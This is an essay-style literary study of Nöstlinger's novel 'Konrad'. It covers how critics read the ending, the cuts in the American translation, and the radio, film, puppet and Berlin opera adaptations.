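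Each adult answers only one of the questions. Egon, who adored the well-behaved Konrad, rejects the rude one, while Berti, who never cared for good behaviour, rejects the boy he used to be. Each may simply be ruling out the Konrad they like less. Together they leave him without a model, although neither has said that he should do without one.

Kitti puts an arm round his shoulders and says, "Ach, Konrad, das kriegen wir schon hin!", roughly "Oh, Konrad, we'll sort it out". She treats his future as something for them to work out together, without giving him an order. In the English edition that Fetz quotes, Kitti says they will "get along somehow", which is more about living together than about what Konrad will be like. Fetz concludes that both sides must adjust and compromise for family life to work, a reading that fits the English wording particularly well. In the Ukrainian version, Kitti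 says they will see what he turns out to be like, which is more open-ended. Fuchs, working from the German, thinks Konrad can now work out who he is and look for his own way.

A reader could still object that Nöstlinger has replaced one imposed behaviour with another. Konrad's friends decide what he should become, train him with pain and sweets, and excuse this by repeating that extraordinary circumstances call for extraordinary measures. The ending partly answers the objection, because nobody wants Konrad to stay that way, and his friends abandon their training within minutes of its success, whereas the factory meant its training to last. But the ending doesn't justify the method, and Konrad's questions suggest that two courses of training have left him better at following instructions than at doing without them. Ng's reading of the book as a plea to accept people as they are fits Berti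 better than Konrad, who had to become unbearable before the factory would leave him alone.

### Alice Miller and the new Pinocchio

Around 1980, when she was reading Alice Miller, Nöstlinger began to have doubts about urging children to resist. Seibert and Mairbäurl suggest that these doubts may have ended, or at least qualified, her anti-authoritarian phase. As examples of what followed, they mention *Olfi Obermeier und der Ödipus* (1985) and *Nagle einen Pudding an die Wand* (1990), comic novels in which parents of the 1968 generation want their children to carry on the anti-authoritarian work. These children are expected to rebel on their parents' behalf, which is close to what Berti asks of Konrad for three days, although Konrad does have the factory to rebel against.

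Nöstlinger wrote about a manufactured boy again in *Der neue Pinocchio* (1988), and this time she took the punishments out. In his birthday speech, Gelberg quotes a letter in which she complains of having spent weeks, even months, cutting everything inhumane out of Collodi's story, along with all the "schwarze Pädagogik". The phrase (literally "black pedagogy") means bringing children up through fear and humiliation, and Miller's books had helped to make it widely known. Nöstlinger cut a scene in which Pinocchio refuses his bitter medicine and four pitch-black rabbits bring in a small coffin. Nikolaus Heidelbach, who illustrated the new version, often regretted the cut because the scene was his favourite passage. Kitti's pin is a much milder threat than the coffin, and she uses it to help a friend, but it also relies on fear.

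## Translations, radio, films and stage versions

The American edition of *Konrad* differed from the British one, but readers were not warned of this. For her *Pinocchio*, Nöstlinger put the word "new" in the title to distinguish it from Collodi's.

### The English and American texts

Anthea Bell translated the novel for British readers. According to Fuchs, the American version of Bell's text radically shortens the detailed portrait of Berti without mentioning the cut. Fuchs thinks this removes Berti's defiance, which Nöstlinger establishes in the first few pages.

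The German opening is leisurely. After the enormous breakfast, Nöstlinger gives examples of the orders that taught Berti to respond to "dear child". Her mother told her to do her homework, dry the dishes and be quiet, and later her husband told her to cook lunch, sew a button on his trousers and wipe the floor. The narrator then refuses to explain why Mr Bartolotti moved out, because that is a private matter. The phrase "dear child" occurs ten times, and Fuchs thinks it helps to characterise a woman who lives alone and looks after herself.

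These pages also prepare readers for Konrad, since Berti's training resembles his. Without them, she could seem merely untidy, and obedience could seem like something only the factory teaches. Fuchs doesn't list the missing sentences, so it is unclear how much of this the American edition lost, but a radical cut here probably damaged the parallel.

Fuchs suggests that the cut may have been made because Americans then had a more conservative idea of the family, and therefore of women. She offers this as something for school classes to investigate. Alternatively, an editor may simply have wanted to get to the tin sooner, since the book begins with a fifty-five-year-old woman's breakfast and takes a while to reach the child. If Franklin Watts's 1977 edition already had the cut, as Fuchs's remark about the time of publication implies, then the Batchelder Award for an outstanding translated book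 went to a text that left out part of the heroine's portrayal.

Bell could not have kept every feature of Nöstlinger's German. Fuchs points out that Nöstlinger puts an article before people's names, as Austrians do in speech, and writes *Brösel* for crumbs where Germans would write *Krümel*. An English translator can reproduce the string of "ands" in the breakfast scene, but "der Konrad" has to become "Konrad". The article sounds homely in Austria, but in English "the Konrad" would make him sound like a product, which is how people at the factory see him.

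Avon's 1983 American paperback of Nöstlinger's *Konrad* has 135 pages and new pictures by Carol Nicklaus. In the summary in its library record, Konrad must learn "normal" child behaviour to avoid being sent back.

### Radio

Fuchs (2011), in an essay on Nöstlinger's work in the media, dates her first radio adaptation to 1972, when Nöstlinger turned her own *Ein Mann für Mama* ("A Man for Mama") into a play for Austrian radio. In 1979 her character Dschi-Dsche-i Wischer talked about his experiences every day on the Austrian station Ö3, and he later became the letter-writer in a book. Fuchs mentions no radio play of *Konrad*, and the novel's history on radio is poorly documented.

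There is clear evidence of one production, from 2018. ZKM's *ARD Children's Radio Play Day* (2018) is the programme of a family event in Karlsruhe, part of the radio play festival of ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters. On 11 November, actors and musicians performed *Konrad* there as a "live music radio play" for children aged seven and over. They held a public dress rehearsal at 11 a.m. and performed the play at 2 p.m., live on radio and online. The day's programme also included *Die feuerrote Friederike*. ZKM does not name the adapter, composer or cast.

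The novel ought to suit radio, because much of Konrad's retraining involves sound. He insults a stranger by telephone, and Kitti drowns out his nice songs with a cowbell. A radio dramatist has to find a way to convey visual details such as the sky-blue uniforms and the green line on Egon's wall, whereas an audiobook narrator can read Nöstlinger's descriptions aloud.

### Claudia Schröder's film

Claudia Schröder directed the German film, *Konrad aus der Konservenbüchse*. Ottokar Runze's production company made it with the public television channel ZDF. According to Filmportal, a database of German cinema, the film runs 80 minutes and was shot in Berlin in April and May 1982.

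Sources date the film differently because some use the year of production and others the premiere. Fuchs gives 1982, the year of production. Deutsches Filminstitut's *Konrad aus der Konservenbüchse*, a short catalogue entry, puts the premiere on 27 January 1983. The German age-rating board examined the film on 30 March 1983 and approved it for children aged six and over, so the January screening may have been a preview or a festival showing. ZDF did not broadcast the film until 19 April 1986.

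The subtitle site Titlovi lists Daniel Thorbecke as Konrad, Alexandra Degen as Kitti and Violetta Ferrari as Berti. Heinz Schubert played Egon. West German viewers already knew Schubert as Alfred Tetzlaff, the ranting household tyrant of the 1970s television comedy *Ein Herz und eine Seele*, so they may have been more ready than the book's readers to laugh at Egon's ideas about fatherhood. The cast also includes a "grey husband" and a "blue man", so Schröder evidently kept Nöstlinger's joke about uniformity, in which the respectable couple wear grey and the factory's staff wear blue.

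It is unclear whether Nöstlinger helped write the film. Titlovi lists her first among seven screenwriters, but Fuchs, who discusses Nöstlinger's scripts in some detail, doesn't include this one. According to Fuchs, Nöstlinger adapted a few of her novels in the 1970s and then left the job to others. Titlovi may have listed her only because she wrote the book.

The film was made in Berlin with German money, although the book is very Viennese. Fuchs admires it and places it among the inspiring works of the new German children's cinema, alongside Ilse Hofmann's *Die Ilse ist weg*, a television film of another Nöstlinger novel. Schröder later wrote and directed a second Nöstlinger film, *Der Zwerg im Kopf* ("The Dwarf in the Head", 1991). No Austrian director made a cinema film from one of her books until Andreas Prochaska in 1998. Fuchs attributes the delay partly to Austria's long lack of special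 funding for children's films.

### The American television version

According to Fuchs, the American *Konrad* of 1985 is the only film in another language based on Nöstlinger's work. It appeared in two parts in *WonderWorks*, a series of family films on American public television. The Turner Classic Movies database gives the date as 7 October 1985 and lists Nell Cox as director, Malcolm Marmorstein as writer and Elliot Friedan as producer.

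Fuchs confuses these credits in her two essays. The first correctly names Cox as director but calls the film Marmorstein's production. The second gives the director as "Elliot Firedgen", which looks like a garbled version of the producer's name. Fuchs also mentions a 100-minute video cassette and explains that the distributor first offered the film as a television serial, then cut it together for video. Turner Classic Movies lists a running time of 60 minutes, which is probably the length of one episode.

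The film broadly follows Nöstlinger's plot. A computer error at the factory sends a perfect child to Bertie Bartolotti (Polly Holliday), whose life and appearance are in constant disarray. He looks like a gremlin until she pours the nutrient solution over his head. Konrad, played by Huckleberry Fox, is eight instead of seven as in the novel. When the factory recalls him, he doesn't want to leave his new family and friends. The synopsis doesn't mention how they keep him, although the retraining they use in the novel is its funniest and most troubling idea.

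Fuchs thinks the film strays far from the German novel and even from the American translation. She objects mainly to the characters, whose political correctness, in her view, completely contradicts what still makes Nöstlinger's book attractive and worth reading. She refers to Eva-Maria Metcalf's essay *Der amerikanische Konrad* (2003) for more on the subject.

Fuchs gives no examples to support this severe criticism, but her concern is easy to understand from the novel. Berti can be neglectful and sly, Kitti trains her best friend with a pin, and Egon meddles in another person's household. If a scriptwriter makes these characters considerate, the audience has less reason to laugh at Egon or to doubt the methods of Berti and Kitti, who save Konrad. Only the factory is left to mock, and the audience can watch the satire without feeling that it applies to them.

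Fuchs's two complaints about America seem opposed, since she suspects that the book was too conservative about women and finds the film too politically correct. Either fault would weaken Berti in much the same way, because her bad manners are part of her argument with respectable people. She loses something whether an editor cuts them for the sake of tradition or a scriptwriter softens them to avoid giving offence.

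### Plays and puppets

The novel has a longer history on stage than on screen. Verlag für Kindertheater published Nöstlinger's own dramatisation in 1975, the same year as the book, so some audiences in the 1970s may well have come across the play first.

Sam Auinger wrote incidental music in 1988 for a production of Nöstlinger's play at the Musisches Zentrum in Linz, according to Music Austria's database of Austrian composers. In November 2021 the Staatstheater Wiesbaden presented *Konrad* for children aged six and over, directed by Stephan Rumphorst, with Gesa Geue as the boy. In the theatre's English summary, Konrad and Mrs Bartolotti together devise the plan to keep him, whereas in the novel Berti and Kitti have to plot without him. The summary may just be imprecise, but if Konrad does help to plan his own disobedience in this version, he has much less to learn.

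The play ran at the Schauspielhaus Salzburg in October 2024, according to Salzburg's tourist office. In November 2026, the youth company of the Württembergische Landesbühne in Esslingen, near Stuttgart, staged a new version, which Frances van Boeckel directed as a family show for the main stage. The critic Gaby Weiß called the production super-funny and sparkling in Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Theater für die ganze Familie* (2026).

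Two quite different versions played in Zurich in a single season. One was Gisbert Näther's one-hour music theatre piece for children of seven and over, with a libretto by Ulla Theißen. It opened at Zurich Opera House on 23 September 2018 and ran until January on a studio stage three floors underground. In Claudia Blersch's production, four performers played six parts. One played Egon as well as Kitti's mother, Mrs Rusika, and another played both Konrad's teacher and Kitti.

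Small casts often double roles to save money, and these pairs also suit the story unusually well. Egon and Mrs Rusika both have firm ideas about how children should behave. The teacher loves Konrad's obedience and Kitti trains him out of it, but both reward the behaviour they want, and Konrad obeys them both. A child who sees the same performer in both parts could notice this sooner than a reader would.

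The puppet company Gustavs Schwestern first performed its own *Konrad* at the Theater Stadelhofen on 3 March 2019, six weeks after Näther's piece closed. The two performers, Surer and Grüter, also wrote the show's teaching pack, and Grüter built the puppets. Tristan Vogt directed. The play is in Swiss German, lasts 50 minutes and is for children aged five and over.

Puppets suit a boy who is not in charge of his own body. In the gym lesson Konrad feels as if somebody had lifted him to his feet, which is what a puppeteer actually does. It is harder to make him seem free later in the story, because a puppeteer is still moving him. People who know the book may also see a joke in the choice of puppets, since Konrad cried at a puppet show.

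### The Berlin opera

The largest stage version is the opera *Konrad oder Das Kind aus der Konservenbüchse* by Samuel Penderbayne, with a libretto by Susanne Lütje and Anne X. Weber. It premiered on 10 October 2025 in a production by Ruth Brauer-Kvam. Komische Oper Berlin's introduction, *Conrad or The factory-made boy*, describes it as a children's opera in three acts that lasts two hours with an interval and is suitable for pupils from the first year of school. Bachtrack's concert listing, *Conrad or The factory-made boy*, lists fourteen performances at Berlin's Schillertheater by the end of that December. Berlin's city portal advertises further performances.

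Lütje and Weber have updated the business satire. The factory is now the Himmelblau ("Sky-Blue") company, which mass-produces model children, and Konrad is its Premium model, Chromo.XY/3859, with a side parting. Berti plans to spend the evening at the opera with Egon, but has to stay at home after she signs for a parcel she can't remember ordering. The model number includes the male sex chromosomes, which brings the story a little closer to the designer babies that later readers have found in it, though Konrad's good behaviour still comes largely from knowing the rules.

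The Berlin casting links the factory to the rest of Konrad's world. One singer plays both the factory director and the teacher, Mr Stainz, who shared a performer with Kitti in Zurich. The adult chorus sings the sky-blue employees and the parents, and the children's chorus sings the school class and the other children in tins. The school therefore looks like a branch of the factory and ordinary pupils look like its products, which is close to Fetz's view that the factory stands for society.

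In *Have fun!*, Penderbayne (2025) explains how he put obedience and disobedience into the music. He believes that children often think in games, and that playfully departing from rules is fun, whereas following them blindly isn't. A composer therefore has to set up rules that the audience can hear before breaking them. He uses ordinary scales, traditional harmony and symmetrical rhythms for the factory, Konrad and other characters who care about rules, then adds deliberate mistakes.

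His main example is the classroom song at the beginning of the second act, *Heute ist uns nicht nach Zahlen* ("We Don't Feel Like Numbers Today"). Berti has asked Konrad always to tell her what he wants, which upsets him because the factory never taught him to notice his own wishes or put them into words. He looks forward to school, where he expects to be given rules and marks, as in the factory. Instead he finds a class already in revolt, which the teacher can barely keep in the room. In the novel, the class is orderly enough for Konrad to stand out by telling tales and coming top.

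The song begins with a small error in the bass. Bass lines in music of Mozart's time often move down by a perfect fourth, which sounds stable. Penderbayne widens the interval by a semitone into a tritone, so it sounds crooked. He mentions that Danny Elfman's theme for *The Simpsons* uses a similar trick. Elsewhere seven instruments play the same fast scale at the same time, but some play C and F while others play C sharp and F sharp, and they keep switching between the two versions.

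Mr Stainz and the children also sing to different kinds of music. When he asks the class to stay seated, he moves fairly conventionally to a closely related key, over a steady beat and light orchestral accompaniment. The children leap between distant keys and break up the beat into bars of seven quavers. Six groups of instruments play their tune across three octaves, while the bass, which would normally steady the music, wavers and drops out. Penderbayne knows that nobody can play this perfectly in tune and wants it to sound like football fans or a school class shouting together.

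Children can hear that the teacher's music is tidy and theirs is not, even if they don't know what a tritone is. This is an advantage over the book, where Nöstlinger has to describe noise in words. But Penderbayne composed the mistakes carefully, and the orchestra has to follow the score exactly to make them, much as Konrad carefully practises being casual. *Have fun!* is the composer's account of what he intended, so it isn't evidence of what six-year-olds in the audience hear.

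The opera's biggest change is to the ending, where it replaces the novel's two cries of "Heaven forbid!" with a finale. Berti sings to Konrad that he can be a good boy, obedient, clever and quiet. Egon sings that he can be a cheeky boy who gets up to nonsense. Kitti tells him that he can always decide again and that she likes both Konrads, and all the children agree with her.

At the end of the opera, Lütje and Weber replace "must" with "may". Egon and Berti each give Konrad permission to be the kind of boy they reject in the book. His classmates, who couldn't stand him when he was good, now accept him either way. This generous ending fits the company's description of the opera as a celebration of diversity and solidarity.

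Penderbayne says that neither the novel nor the opera demonises rules or the wish for them. This is clearly true of the opera but less true of the novel, where Berti has no kind words for good behaviour and nobody promises Konrad that he may go back to it. The opera mostly solves the problem that the novel's ending leaves him with. This makes the story more comforting for children who like rules, but it weakens the satire of adults who love a child only conditionally.

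Konrad is also a little less free in the opera's finale than it sounds. Soon after he comes out of the tin, he asks Berti what he is allowed to do. At the end she and Egon are still telling him, though the list is much longer, and the idea that he could decide for himself comes from Kitti.
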